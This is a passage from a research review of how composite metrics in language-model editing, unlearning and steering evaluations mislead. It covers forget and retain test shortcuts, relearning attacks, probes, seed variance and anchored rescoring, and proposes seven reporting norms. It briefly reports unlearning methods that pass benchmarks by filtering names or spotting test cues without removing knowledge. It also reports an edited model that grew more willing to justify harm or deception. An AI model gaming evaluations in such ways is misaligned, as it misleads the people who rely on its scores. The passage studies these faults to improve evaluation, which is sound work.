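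This inflation carries over into composites, including harmonic means. After 1,000 successive edits to Llama 3, GRACE's efficacy was 36.8% under the usual test and 2.2% when the model wrote its own answers. Preservation was perfect under both tests, so the harmonic mean of efficacy and preservation was 0.54 under the usual test and 0.04 under the other. A harmonic mean gives a do-nothing control a score near zero only if the test measures the control's efficacy as near zero, and here the usual test measured 36.8%.

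### Small changes to unlearning tests

Unlearning benchmarks usually test the forget set and the retain set with separate questions. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, reviewed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% tested their methods this way. An unlearning method can do well on these benchmarks by recognizing which set a question comes from.

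They tested this on TOFU by putting two questions in one prompt, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. A model trained only on the retained data gets the first wrong and the second right. A model unlearned by preference optimization, which trains it to decline questions about the forget set, refused the whole prompt, although it answered the second question well when asked it alone. ECO, which trains a classifier to spot forget-set questions and then corrupts the model's input, failed to catch one such prompt, and the model answered both questions correctly. Asking the questions one at a time misses both the loss of retained knowledge in the first case and the survival of forgotten knowledge in the second.

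Gradient ascent was much less sensitive to the pairing, although its retain-set score was lower to begin with. A composite based on separate questions could therefore rank a method higher even though it performs worse on ordinary mixed requests.

A change to multiple-choice questions had a similar effect. RMU had removed hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B with little loss on MMLU. Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term irrelevant to the question but common in the unlearning data. Accuracy fell by 27% for the unlearned model and by 12% for the original. On college biology, the drops were 20% and 2%. The original model's results are needed to separate the harm done by unlearning from the ordinary fragility of multiple-choice tests.

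A method can also score well on a benchmark without removing any knowledge from the model. Nearly every TOFU question or answer includes the author's full name, so Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that refuses to answer whenever it finds a forgotten author's name. It blocked at least 99.7% of forget-set questions and no retain-set questions, but the underlying model kept all its knowledge. ECO's classifier relied on a similar shortcut for hazardous knowledge. The test software added a topic line to each question, and the word "college" appeared only in the retain set. Without that line, the classifier was right 37% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

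Filters can be a sensible way to keep a chatbot from discussing a topic, but they do not remove the data's influence from the model. A score based on replies to a fixed list of questions does not distinguish filtering from removal.

### Tests that teach the model again

A stricter test is to try to restore the forgotten knowledge, for example by briefly training the unlearned model on related data. If accuracy on the forget set recovers, researchers often conclude that unlearning had only hidden the knowledge. But Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that the test itself can supply the missing knowledge.

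Researchers wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on up to 500 of them. Its accuracy rose significantly on questions about other invented authors it had never encountered. The answers must share patterns that a model can learn from questions about some authors and apply to others. An unlearned model could improve in the same way even if it had kept none of the information it was meant to forget.

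Feng and colleagues found that specially optimized prompts can carry information about the answers too. They also found that an attack that seemed to recover most of the knowledge on multiple-choice questions recovered little when the model had to write out its answers. They recommend that tests add as little information as possible and cover the ways people will use the model. When a test involves retraining, a natural control is to give a retain-only model the same extra training. Only recovery beyond that model's gain is evidence of hidden knowledge.

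*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested whether unlearning can be reversed. On the model Yi-6B, unlearning lowered forget-set accuracy from 78.9% to as little as 58.2%, and a single pass of training on the forget set brought it back to about 77% for some methods. Because that training used the forgotten data itself, the recovery alone doesn't show whether the knowledge was still in the model or was learned again.

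The stronger evidence is that the model's internal representations often stayed close to the original's while accuracy fell. Sometimes accuracy collapsed on both the forget and retain sets and then recovered on both. An ordinary composite would score such a model as severely damaged, although it still had most of its knowledge. Permanent forgetting without other damage was rare, and Xu, Yue and colleagues report one apparent case.

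In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) tested whether image classifiers retain knowledge of a class after unlearning it. A classifier trained on random labels to unlearn one class of the CIFAR-10 dataset never identified that class correctly afterward. But a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal features, still recognized the class 92.5% of the time, compared with 94.0% for the original network.

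A probe also needs a control, such as a network retrained without the forgotten class. The probe still recognized the class 77.4% of the time in that network, because features learned from other classes were enough to distinguish it. The unlearned network's score was about 91% of the way from the retrained network's score to the original's, so much of the information about the class survived. But for one CIFAR-100 class, the probe scored higher on the retrained network (85.2%) than on the original (75.0%), so a high probe score there is not evidence that unlearning failed.

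### General ability after many edits

Tests of neighbouring facts can also miss the loss of abilities unrelated to the edited facts. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, edited several models one fact at a time and tested them on knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, reading and safety. Most editing methods left these abilities intact only when they made fewer than about 20 edits. KN ruined Llama-2-7B in under ten edits, while PMET did little harm even after hundreds. Safety weakened to some extent after a few dozen edits.

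After 10,000 successive edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models responded to every input with an empty string or random characters. MEMIT's composite score of 85.8 is for 10,000 CounterFact edits made in one batch, so someone who edits a model whenever a fact changes could get a very different result.

A more recent paper, *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026), measured editing success and general ability on the same models. It tested five combinations of model and method. After 1,000 edits, three of them were at about chance level on MMLU, with accuracies of 27.5% for AlphaEdit on Qwen, 24.3% for MEMIT on Mistral and 21.3% for aggressive fine-tuning on Mistral. Throughout, efficacy stayed at 100% and preservation on neighbouring facts looked normal.

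In these three combinations, neither efficacy nor neighbourhood preservation fell enough to show the collapse, so no mean of the two would have revealed it. MEMIT on Qwen kept an MMLU accuracy of 60.5%, so an editor's good result on one model does not guarantee a good result on another. Researchers have to measure general ability on the model they edited.

### Searching for unexpected side effects

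A fixed set of tests covers only the side effects that its designers thought of. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, start from the models' own replies:

1. They group prompts by topic and have the original and modified models answer the same prompts.
2. A language model reads about 20 pairs of replies from one group and writes a hypothesis about how the two models differ.
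3. A second language model gets that hypothesis and new replies without being told which model wrote them. It scores how well each reply fits the description of one model or the other.
4. A statistical test checks whether the scores separate the two models, with a correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

To check the method, they gave a model hidden instructions to adopt one of 36 personas, such as a particular attitude or interest, and searched for differences from the same model without the instructions. In every run, at least one confirmed hypothesis described the persona, even though they left out prompts about it. On average, 65% of the prompt groups produced such a hypothesis.

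They then examined Llama 3 8B after ten ROME edits and a Llama-2-7B model from which other researchers had tried to remove knowledge of Harry Potter. The table shows how many hypotheses passed the statistical test, averaged over three runs.

| Source of prompts | Hypotheses tested | Confirmed, edited model | Confirmed, unlearned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about personality and values | 135 | 41.0 | 0 |
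| BOLD, openings for the model to complete | 50 | 37.3 | 10.0 |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite misconceptions | 15 | 12.7 | 0.7 |

Ten edits are within the range that Li and colleagues found harmless for most editors, yet the edited model behaved differently on many kinds of prompt. It often drifted towards the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. One of the edits involved Tirana, the capital of Albania, so the drift looks like spillover from the edited facts. The model also tended to turn conversations into questionnaires or assessments, and was more willing to justify harm or deception. A conventional test of the same personality traits, based on the probabilities of "yes" and "no", showed almost no change.

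The unlearned model showed no confirmed differences in personality or values. When asked to complete sentences about people and other named subjects, it more often left blanks, gave vague replies or made factual mistakes. These side effects were mild. Given a confirmed hypothesis, the second language model separated the two models' replies with an average AUC of about 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing. For the edited model, the averages ranged from 0.63 to 0.71.

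A confirmed hypothesis can still be partly wrong, because it often combines several differences and the statistical test establishes only that the whole description helps tell the models apart. Pope and colleagues did not separately test the broader themes that a language model drew from the hypotheses, including the one about harm and deception. The results also depend on the prompts. A search that used only the personality statements would have found nothing wrong with the unlearned model. The search costs about nine cents per hypothesis, which is cheap enough to run it before choosing preservation tests. A targeted test can then measure how often each suspected side effect occurs.

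## Averages over cases, strengths and training runs

Researchers usually average a test's hundreds of separate results before they compute a composite. They also decide which strength or checkpoint to report, and how many trained models to start from. Each of these steps can hide a failure that the test detected.

### A few edits that ruin the model

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited GPT-J and GPT-2 XL one fact after another, using four random samples of 1,000 facts from CounterFact. During editing, they checked whether each new edit worked, whether the model still retained earlier edits, and how well it did on four ordinary language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence.

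With ROME, the models declined in two phases. In the first, which Gupta and colleagues call gradual forgetting, almost every new edit worked, but the neighborhood score fell steadily, some earlier edits faded and the task scores drifted down. The second, catastrophic forgetting, began with a single edit, which they call a disabling edit. The model lost almost all of its earlier edits and could no longer do any of the tasks, and further edits began to fail. Disabling edits left the edited layer about 400 times as far from its original weights as normal edits did, so the size of the weight change can serve as an easily computed warning.

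A few edits that ruin the model barely lower an average over edits. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 edits, each on a fresh copy of the model, and 998 score 0.90 while two ruin their copies and score 0. The average is 0.898. But if every edit carries the same 2 in 1,000 risk, someone who makes 500 edits to one model has a 63% chance of ruining it.

The average also depends on when the researcher tests each edit. Fine-tuning with limited weight changes was almost as good as ROME at adding each new fact, but the model retained only a handful of earlier edits at any time. This method would get a high efficacy score if the researcher tested each edit immediately after making it, but a very low one if they tested all the edits at the end.

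Averaging over several runs can make abrupt forgetting look gradual. Models edited with ROME collapsed after as few as 100 edits in some samples and as many as 1,000 in others. If four models collapse abruptly after 100, 400, 700 and 1,000 edits, their average score falls in steps and looks like a gradual decline.

Later work found that efficacy can stay at 100% while general ability collapses, as in the 2026 experiments on sequential editing.

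### Net change and flipped answers

An average over questions can also hide changes that cancel out. Suppose an unmodified model gets 70 of 100 preservation questions right, and two interventions have these effects:

| Intervention | Right answers lost | Right answers gained | Accuracy afterwards | Net change | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 68% | −2% | 2% |
| B | 20 | 18 | 68% | −2% | 38% |

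With *n* questions, the last two columns are

net change = (gains − losses) / *n*

share flipped = (gains + losses) / *n*

Any composite built on accuracy treats A and B as equally harmless, although B changed the outcome on 19 times as many questions.

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026) used both quantities to study whether robots benefit from a memory of past events. They ran the same trials with the memory intact and with it altered. In one set of 388 pairs, they changed the stored numbers by the smallest amount the computer could represent. That change, together with the procedure for installing it, flipped 11.9% of outcomes between success and failure, while exact repeats flipped none. The robot succeeded at close to the chance rate in these trials, which may have made its outcomes easy to flip.

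The share of flipped answers therefore needs its own control. If a language model picks its words partly at random, two runs of the unmodified model will disagree on some questions. For steering, a random vector of the same size as the steering vector shows how many answers flip under any disturbance of that strength.

Flips are most informative when a model has little accuracy to lose. In the SemEval contest, the smaller model's MMLU accuracy was 27% before unlearning. If unlearning reduced it to random guessing, its accuracy would fall by only 2 points, to 25%. But it would now get three quarters of the questions it had answered correctly wrong, and a quarter of those it had answered incorrectly right, so about 38% of its answers would flip. That would show that unlearning had changed the model's behaviour far more than the 2-point drop suggests. It wouldn't prove that the model had lost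 knowledge, since many of its original answers may have been guesses too.

Neither quantity counts a change from one wrong answer to another. To detect those changes, researchers have to compare the answers themselves.

### Choosing a setting by the score it will report

When researchers pick the setting with the best composite score and then report that score on the same questions, part of it is luck.

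Suppose all of a method's settings are equally good, with a true composite of 0.600, and each measured score has random error with a standard deviation of about 0.010. On average, the best of 3 settings will score 0.608, the best of 9 will score 0.615, and the best of 27 will score 0.620. The method looks better the more settings its developers try. The effect is usually smaller in practice, because settings differ in quality and those tested on the same questions share some of their errors.

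In *Open-MMUnlearning*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) compared ten unlearning methods for models that process both images and text. They chose each method's checkpoint by the mean of its forget quality and model utility, then averaged those two scores with a robustness score to get the overall score. They used the same data to choose checkpoints and to report results, and they warn that the overall score "may be optimistic". They treat small differences between methods as descriptive only.

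The number of settings tried also differed between methods.

| Model or method | Settings tried | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 9 | 0.647 |
| MIP-Editor | 27 | 0.647 |
| UNDIAL | 27 | 0.640 |
| Retain-only model | none | 0.638 |
| RMU | 27 | 0.632 |
| MMUnlearner | 9 | 0.632 |
| NPO | 27 | 0.630 |
| MANU | 3 | 0.627 |
| Original model | none | 0.622 |
| KL | 9 | 0.617 |
| Gradient ascent | 3 | 0.574 |
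| SMFA | 9 | 0.546 |

The best methods score only 0.025 higher overall than the original model. If random error in the selection score had a standard deviation of 0.010, the best of 27 equally good settings would gain about 0.020 on that score by luck. Two thirds of this gain, or 0.013, would carry over into the overall score, and that is about half of the best methods' lead.

Chen and colleagues did not include the original model among the candidates when choosing checkpoints. The original model's selection score was 0.55, higher than that of the checkpoints chosen for KL (0.54), SMFA (0.43) and gradient ascent (0.42). If it had been a candidate, the same rule would have selected it for all three methods.

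Yang and colleagues make a similar admission about SteerScope. For their tests of other languages and smaller training sets, they fixed each method's steering strength at the value with the best AxBench score on the full English evaluation. They say this "may introduce some optimism". The effect is probably small, because they chose one strength per method for all concepts. Choosing a separate strength for each concept creates many more opportunities to select a score that is high by chance, so it was important that Wu and colleagues chose strengths on one half of the instructions and reported results on the other.

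*FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) describes a similar safeguard. The researchers choose each method's strength on separate calibration data, then keep it fixed for every test. If several nearby strengths score about equally well, they prefer one from a stable range to an isolated peak, because some methods behave erratically as the strength changes.

Using separate data removes the effect of luck, but it doesn't correct faults in the composite score. For example, Tang and Khanna's score would probably have favoured the same repetitive model on new questions.

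### Trade-off curves

Researchers can avoid choosing a single setting by reporting all of them:

1. Run each method at a range of strengths, including zero.
2. Measure efficacy and preservation separately at each strength.
3. Plot one against the other and join each method's points in order of strength.

If one method has higher efficacy than another at every level of preservation, it is better no matter how much damage a user will accept. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much damage is acceptable. The plot also avoids comparing strengths directly, which would be meaningless because a strength of 2 in one method has no fixed relation to a strength of 2 in another.

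In *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), ordinary steering of Llama-3.1-8B's attention queries produced slightly stronger effects as the strength increased, but the model's usefulness fell severely. When steered towards power-seeking, for instance, the model produced the false claim that a mathematics problem did not give the price of a pizza. The paper's own method, SKOP, had a slightly lower maximum effect but kept usefulness stable at every strength. Comparing only the maximum effects would have favoured ordinary steering.

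Curves can also show when an improvement comes only from a different setting. Karvonen and colleagues advise testing sparse autoencoders at several levels of sparsity (how few features are active at once), because many of the metrics they use depend strongly on sparsity. If each design is tested at only one level, a new design may score better only because it is sparser.

### Efficacy at a fixed level of preservation

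A leaderboard needs one number per method. To get it from a curve, a researcher can first set the maximum acceptable loss, then report the highest efficacy among the settings within that limit.

In SAEBench's unlearning test, Karvonen and colleagues try 16 combinations of settings for suppressing the autoencoder features that are active on hazardous biology texts but rarely on ordinary ones. The test's gate requires 0.99 accuracy on unrelated questions from four MMLU subjects.

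A minimum of 0.99 is possible even for a model as small as Gemma-2-2B because the test includes only questions that the unmodified model answers correctly however the options are ordered. The unmodified model therefore scores 1.00 by construction, and an intervention must lose less than 1% of those answers to meet the minimum. Gains cannot hide losses because there are no wrong answers to correct, so the net loss equals the share of answers that the intervention changes from right to wrong.

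This is far stricter than the SemEval gate, which let a model lose half of its above-chance accuracy. But it still protects only what the four subjects measure, and it doesn't test the model's writing. The reported result is also the best of up to 16, so it may be partly due to luck.

The chosen limit can decide the result, as it did when Heyman and Vandeputte compared steering methods at two levels of coherence. Giving results at several limits, as Raj does, lets readers see whether the ranking holds.

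### Equalizing retention before comparing

Sometimes none of a method's settings lands near the chosen level of preservation. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, found that unlearning results were so sensitive to settings that even intensive tuning often failed to restore retention. They instead adjust each model after unlearning, by mixing its weights with the original ones:

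mixed weights = (1 − *β*) · original weights + *β* · unlearned weights

At *β* = 0 the mixture is the original model, and at *β* = 1 it is the fully unlearned one. The comparison then has three steps:

1. Measure how well the original model reproduces the data it should retain.
2. For each method, find the largest *β* at which the mixture keeps a chosen share of that score, such as 95%.
3. Compare how much of the forget set each mixture can still reproduce.

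Wang and colleagues measure both sets by extraction strength, which is 1 minus the smallest share of an answer that the model must be given to complete the rest exactly. They chose it over four other measures because it was the most robust when they attacked the unlearned models, for instance by retraining them briefly or probing their internal activations.

The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B after unlearning 5% of TOFU's data. The share of retention kept is calculated from their scores.

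| Model or method | Retained data (higher is better) | Share of retention kept | Forget set (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.828 | 100% | 0.774 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.778 | 94% | 0.703 |
| Preference optimization | 0.772 | 93% | 0.550 |
| GradDiff | 0.743 | 90% | 0.339 |
| KL | 0.721 | 87% | 0.095 |
| NPO | 0.721 | 87% | 0.110 |
| RMU | 0.711 | 86% | 0.403 |

Before calibration, gradient ascent had extraction strengths near 0 on both the forget set and the retained data, so it looked excellent at forgetting but had ruined the model. Mixing restored most of the retained data but also undid nearly all of the forgetting. On the smaller model Phi-1.5, calibrated preference optimization left the forget-set score slightly higher than before unlearning in two of three tests, so it had removed nothing measurable in those tests.

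The calibration is only approximate, since retention in the table ranges from 86% to 94%. NPO's lower retention may account for part of its advantage over gradient ascent, but it is unlikely to explain such a large difference on the forget set. KL and NPO have the same retention, so their nearly equal scores are directly comparable.

Mixing also has to change the model smoothly for the comparison to be fair. Wang and colleagues found that it generally did for four methods on two models. But a method could work well at its final weights and badly halfway to them, and calibration would then understate how well the method works. Calibration also matches models on only one kind of preservation, so two models with equal retention on TOFU can still differ in fluency or general knowledge.

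### Differences between training runs

Training a model involves random choices, such as its initial weights and the order of its data. A number called a seed determines these choices, so training with a different seed gives a slightly different model. Many unlearning methods also involve random choices. Researchers often repeat the unlearning with several seeds but start from the same trained model each time.

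Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, tested whether this is enough. They trained a ResNet-18 image classifier with 75 different seeds and ran each unlearning method, whether stochastic or deterministic, 10 times on every trained model. They repeated this for five forgotten classes in each of three scenarios. The table gives standard deviations in percentage points, calculated from the average variances, for the two scenarios in which the model had to forget an entire class.

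| Method | Forget accuracy, between trained models | Forget accuracy, between unlearning runs | Retain accuracy, between trained models | Retain accuracy, between unlearning runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, corrected code | 21.3 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 |
| SSD, original code | 0.3 | 0.2 | 11.0 | 6.4 |
| UNSIR | 6.2 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Bad Teacher | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Random Labels | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

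SSD shrinks the weights that matter most to the forget set. In its original code, the importance scores depended on how the data was grouped, which Lanyon and colleagues corrected. The corrected method's forget accuracy varied by about 21 points from one trained model to another. Repeating the method on a single model doesn't reveal this variation, because the result is the same every time. Some of the variation may come from the method's settings, which Lanyon and colleagues did not retune after the correction.

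More unlearning runs cannot make up for having only one trained model. With *I* trained models and *J* unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average result is

(1 / *I*) · (*σ*²<sub>train</sub> + *σ*²<sub>unlearn</sub> / *J*)

where the two *σ*² terms are the variances between trained models and between unlearning runs. Increasing *J* shrinks only the second term. For UNSIR's forget accuracy, ten unlearning runs on one model give an average with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. One run on each of ten models gives 2.5. A researcher who looked only at the spread of the ten runs on one model would estimate the uncertainty at about 1.5 points, less than a quarter of its real size.

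Training usually costs much more than unlearning, so several unlearning runs per model can still be worthwhile. Lanyon and colleagues derive the most efficient number as

*J* = √((*σ*²<sub>unlearn</sub> / *σ*²<sub>train</sub>) · (*c*<sub>train</sub> / *c*<sub>unlearn</sub>))

rounded up, where *c*<sub>train</sub> is the cost of training one model and *c*<sub>unlearn</sub> the cost of unlearning and testing once. If the variances are equal and training costs nine times as much, three unlearning runs per model are best.

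How much of the variation comes from the unlearning runs rather than the trained models depends on the task as well as the method. When the model had to forget only part of a broader class, the variance in forget accuracy for Random Labels was 43 from the unlearning runs and 7 between trained models.

There is less evidence for language models. Lanyon and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU with five seeds and unlearned 1% of the data once from each model. With gradient ascent, model utility and forget quality both varied across nearly their full possible range. Forget quality is a p-value, so some of its spread may be ordinary noise, but that doesn't explain the spread in utility. A paper that used only one of these five models could have reported either successful unlearning or a badly damaged model. Each model took about ten minutes to train, so training several models of this size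 is practical.

Steering vectors also depend on their training data. Yang and colleagues therefore compute each vector from several subsets of the same size and measure how much the gain in AxBench score varies. In any of these experiments, reporting only the best run would inflate the result by chance, the same bias that separate calibration data removes.

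## Reporting norms and a worked report

Readers could spot most of the failures in published composites if authors followed the seven norms below. The norms are a proposal, not an established standard, although several benchmarks already meet some of them. They are listed in the order a researcher would apply them.

1. Score four controls in the same way as the interventions: the unmodified model, a deliberately wrecked model, a random intervention of the same size and, where possible, a retain-only or prompted model.
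2. Use the controls to rescale each measure, so that 0 means failure and 1 means the best attainable result.
3. Write down the formula, its weights, the order of averaging and any gates before seeing how the interventions score.
4. Print every component beside the composite, in its original units.
5. Report the worst component and the worst cases.
6. Plot efficacy against preservation over a range of strengths.
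7. Give intervals over test cases and over trained models.

### The four controls

Evaluating the unmodified model takes one extra run. That run should use the same prompts, software and sampling settings as the runs for the edited, unlearned or steered models, because a difference in any of these can look like an effect of the intervention.

A researcher can make a wrecked model by adding noise to the weights until the outputs are random, or by running gradient ascent until the outputs no longer depend on the prompt. Both kinds are worth making because they can score differently on the same test.

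The results of Chen and colleagues show why the table should include a wrecked model. Gradient ascent cut their model's utility from 0.421 to 0.066, but its overall score was still 0.574, 92% of the original model's 0.622. It also had the highest robustness score of the ten methods, 0.881. Many of the robustness tests check whether an attack can recover the forgotten answers, and a model that can answer almost nothing passes them easily. Chen and colleagues warn that the score may partly reflect this general damage.

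A random intervention shows how much of the effect comes from the chosen change and how much would follow from any disturbance of that size. This can be a random vector of the same length for steering, or a random change of the same magnitude to the same layer for editing. Muratore and Mathis used such a control when they steered Gemma-2 to answer multiple-choice questions as if the correct option were in a position of their choosing. Their method succeeded on 94.8% of requests, compared with 34.2% when the same controller was restricted to an equal number of random directions.

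The fourth control shows what a good result looks like. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) tests editing methods on TOFU and reports the retain-only model's utility, 0.614, in the same table. One of the methods, IKE, puts the new information in the prompt without changing the weights. When it supplied incorrect answers about the forgotten authors, utility was 0.603. This is 98% of the retain-only model's score, but readers who assumed that the best possible score was 1 could mistake it for a 40% loss. Two of the four standard unlearning methods in the table had a utility of 0.000.

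The natural reference for steering is a model prompted to produce the same behaviour. If steering does no better than prompting, a developer may have little reason to use it.

### Anchored scores

An anchored score rescales a measure *x* by two reference results:

anchored score = (*x* − control) / (best − control)

Values below 0 become 0, and values above 1 become 1. The formula also works when lower is better. If the unmodified model answers 44% of a set of hazardous questions correctly and the ideal is 25%, a model that answers 30% correctly scores (30 − 44)/(25 − 44), or 0.74.

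Efficacy and preservation need different controls, because they fail in different ways.

| Measure | Control, which scores 0 | Best, which scores 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy, generalization | Unmodified model | Editing: 100%. Unlearning: retain-only model. Steering: top of the scale |
| Preservation | Wrecked model, or chance level if no wrecked model is available | Unmodified model, or retain-only model for unlearning |

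With these anchors, the do-nothing control scores 0 on efficacy and the wrecked model scores 0 on preservation. All the usual rules except the arithmetic mean then give both a composite of 0.

For unlearning, where a model can forget too much, the score should instead fall with distance from the retain-only result in either direction.

Some published scores anchor only some of their terms to a baseline. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) introduces S-Unlearning, the product of an unlearning term and a utility term. The utility term is (*R* − 0.25)/0.75, where *R* is accuracy on four-option questions, so a model reduced to guessing gets an overall score of 0. But for toxicity removal, the unlearning term is 1 minus the toxicity score, which doesn't account for how toxic the model was before.

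Suppose the unmodified model has a toxicity of 0.30 and an accuracy of 0.58. Its utility term is 0.44 and its unlearning term is 0.70, for a composite of 0.31. An intervention that removed all toxicity and did no damage would score 0.44, so the unmodified model already gets 70% of the score for a perfect result. If the unlearning term were rescaled to be 0 at a toxicity of 0.30, and the utility term to be 1 at an accuracy of 0.58, the unmodified model would score 0 and the perfect intervention would score 1.

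### Anchors that move

The anchors should be fixed controls, not the best and worst methods in the table. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) rescales forgetting by giving 1 to the method that forgets most and 0 to the method that forgets least. Its composite is a geometric mean of the rescaled scores, so adding or removing a method can change the other methods' scores and even their order.

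In this invented example, the composite is the geometric mean of a rescaled forgetting score and a raw utility score. Methods A, B and C still reproduce 10%, 30% and 50% of the forget set. A has a utility of 0.5 and B has 0.7.

| Methods in the table | A, forgetting | B, forgetting | A, composite | B, composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| A, B, C and one that reproduces 100% | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

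A leads until someone adds a method that forgets nothing, and then B leads, although neither A nor B has changed.

Fixed anchors can be too close together to give a reliable score. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, the original model's forget quality is 0.687 and that of the retain-only model, which is the ideal, is 0.696. The gap is only 0.009, so a random error of 0.005 would move an anchored score by more than half of its range. The best method's forget quality was 0.781, which differs from the original model's by about ten times that gap. A measure that barely separates a model trained on the data from one trained without it cannot show whether a third model has forgotten it. The remedy is a better measure, because rescaling would only magnify the noise.

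For a similar problem, Yang and colleagues report the share of a steering method's gain that carries over to other languages only if the gain in English is at least 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 2. For anchored scores, a sensible rule is to require a gap of at least ten times the measure's standard error. The error in the anchored score is then at most 0.1, not counting error in the anchors.

### Writing down the formula and the gates

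A printed formula can still be ambiguous. Readers also need to know whether the authors combined the measures before or after averaging across cases, what weight each measure has after any nested averages, and how the code treats zeros and missing values. Chen and colleagues state that they calculate from unrounded values, keep zeros, and print a dash if a required component is missing.

A gate is easier to interpret on the anchored scale, where the SemEval minimum for MMLU accuracy is only 0.50. For general ability, a gate of 0.90 is a reasonable default when the intervention is meant to change one fact or behaviour, though a developer who will deploy the model may want a stricter one. Fluency needs a gate too, because many benchmarks leave it out of the composite.

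Authors should set gates after running the controls but before scoring any intervention. The controls show what range is possible. Once authors know the interventions' scores, they can too easily choose a threshold that the favoured method passes. A dated file in a public code repository is enough to document the choice.

A harm that nobody would accept in exchange for efficacy, such as more compliance with harmful requests, should have its own gate.

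### Worst cases and intervals

A developer can use the worst component score to see where a method fails, and can often learn why from the worst cases. When Meng and colleagues compared editors on 27 kinds of fact, every editor had trouble with facts about which sport an athlete plays. A single average over all records hides that weakness. For large test sets, it is useful to report the average over the worst tenth of cases alongside the overall average.

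Yang and colleagues calculate intervals for their steering results by resampling. They draw concepts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculate every score. They do this 5,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Each draw keeps a concept's results at all steering strengths together, which avoids adding noise to the comparison between strengths. They also recalculate the composite in every draw, which is the right approach for any composite, especially a minimum, whose lowest component can change between draws.

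These intervals show how much the result depends on the choice of concepts. Yang and colleagues note that the intervals leave out variation from training seeds, regenerating the replies and rejudging them. A paper should state such omissions beside the interval, because readers tend to assume it covers all the uncertainty.

Repeating every experiment with several seeds can take too much compute. Muratore and Mathis ran most of their comparisons once, but repeated one of them three times and found a spread of 0.9 percentage points, about as much as a single test pair contributes to the score. A lead of half a point in that comparison is therefore not meaningful, but the spread in the others could be different.

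### MEMIT's four editors rescored

Meng and colleagues' comparison of editors after 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J has enough published numbers for a worked example. The anchors for efficacy are the unedited model's 15.2 and a best of 100. For generalization they are 17.7 and 100. For preservation, measured by the neighborhood score, they are the chance level of 50 and the unedited model's 83.5. The calculation for MEMIT is:

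efficacy: (98.9 − 15.2) / (100 − 15.2) = 0.99

generalization: (88.6 − 17.7) / (100 − 17.7) = 0.86

preservation: (73.7 − 50) / (83.5 − 50) = 0.71

The composite is the lowest of the three, 0.71. The table gives the same calculation for every editor. Meng and colleagues also applied MEMIT to GPT-NeoX, a larger model, and the last row uses the scores of the unedited GPT-NeoX as anchors.

| Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Preservation | Minimum | Published *S* |
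|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 22.4 |
| MEND | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.985 | 0.006 | 23.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.993 | 0.721 | 0 | 0 | 67.6 |
| ROME, repeated | 0.413 | 0.397 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 50.3 |
| MEMIT | 0.987 | 0.861 | 0.707 | 0.71 | 85.8 |
| MEMIT on GPT-NeoX | 0.966 | 0.782 | 0.658 | 0.66 | 82.0 |

The three failed editors score far apart on the published scale, and fine-tuning looks like a respectable second. After rescoring, all three are at or near 0. The component scores show that MEND failed on efficacy and generalization, while fine-tuning and repeated ROME failed on preservation.

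The published intervals support this reading. MEND's efficacy is 15.7 ± 0.7, which includes the unedited model's 15.2. ROME's neighborhood score is 50.2 ± 0.6, which includes 50. If the anchors are exact, MEMIT's interval of ±0.5 points gives a preservation of 0.69 to 0.72. Fine-tuning's neighborhood score of 46.9 is clearly below chance, and its preservation would be −0.09 without clipping. Because clipping hides this, the report should also include scores in their original units.

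### What the rescored table misses

Fine-tuning scores 0 because of its effect on neighbouring facts, not because the model could no longer write. If its neighborhood score had been 70, its composite would have been 0.60, even with the same collapse in its text. A fluency gate that required the text to keep at least 95% of the unedited model's entropy would catch this. Fine-tuning would fail with 47%, and MEMIT would pass with more than 99%. Repeated ROME would fail only narrowly, with 94.7%, so entropy alone is a weak test of whether text makes sense.

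The table also assumes that a wrecked model scores 50 on neighbouring facts, but some score higher. Suppose a model whose output doesn't depend on the prompt favours the new answer in 40% of records. Its three raw scores are 40, 40 and 60, and its anchored scores are 0.29, 0.27 and 0.30. Its composite would be 0.27 even though it no longer responds to its input. Running such a model as a control would reveal the problem, and using its score of 60 as the preservation anchor would bring its composite to 0.

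Other kinds of damage are absent because the underlying tests never looked for them. The scores cover none of the following:

- other facts about the edited subject
- neighbouring facts in a text that mentions the edit
- mathematics, programming and other general abilities
- the effect of making the edits one after another
- whether the new answer is the model's first choice, as opposed to merely more probable than the old one

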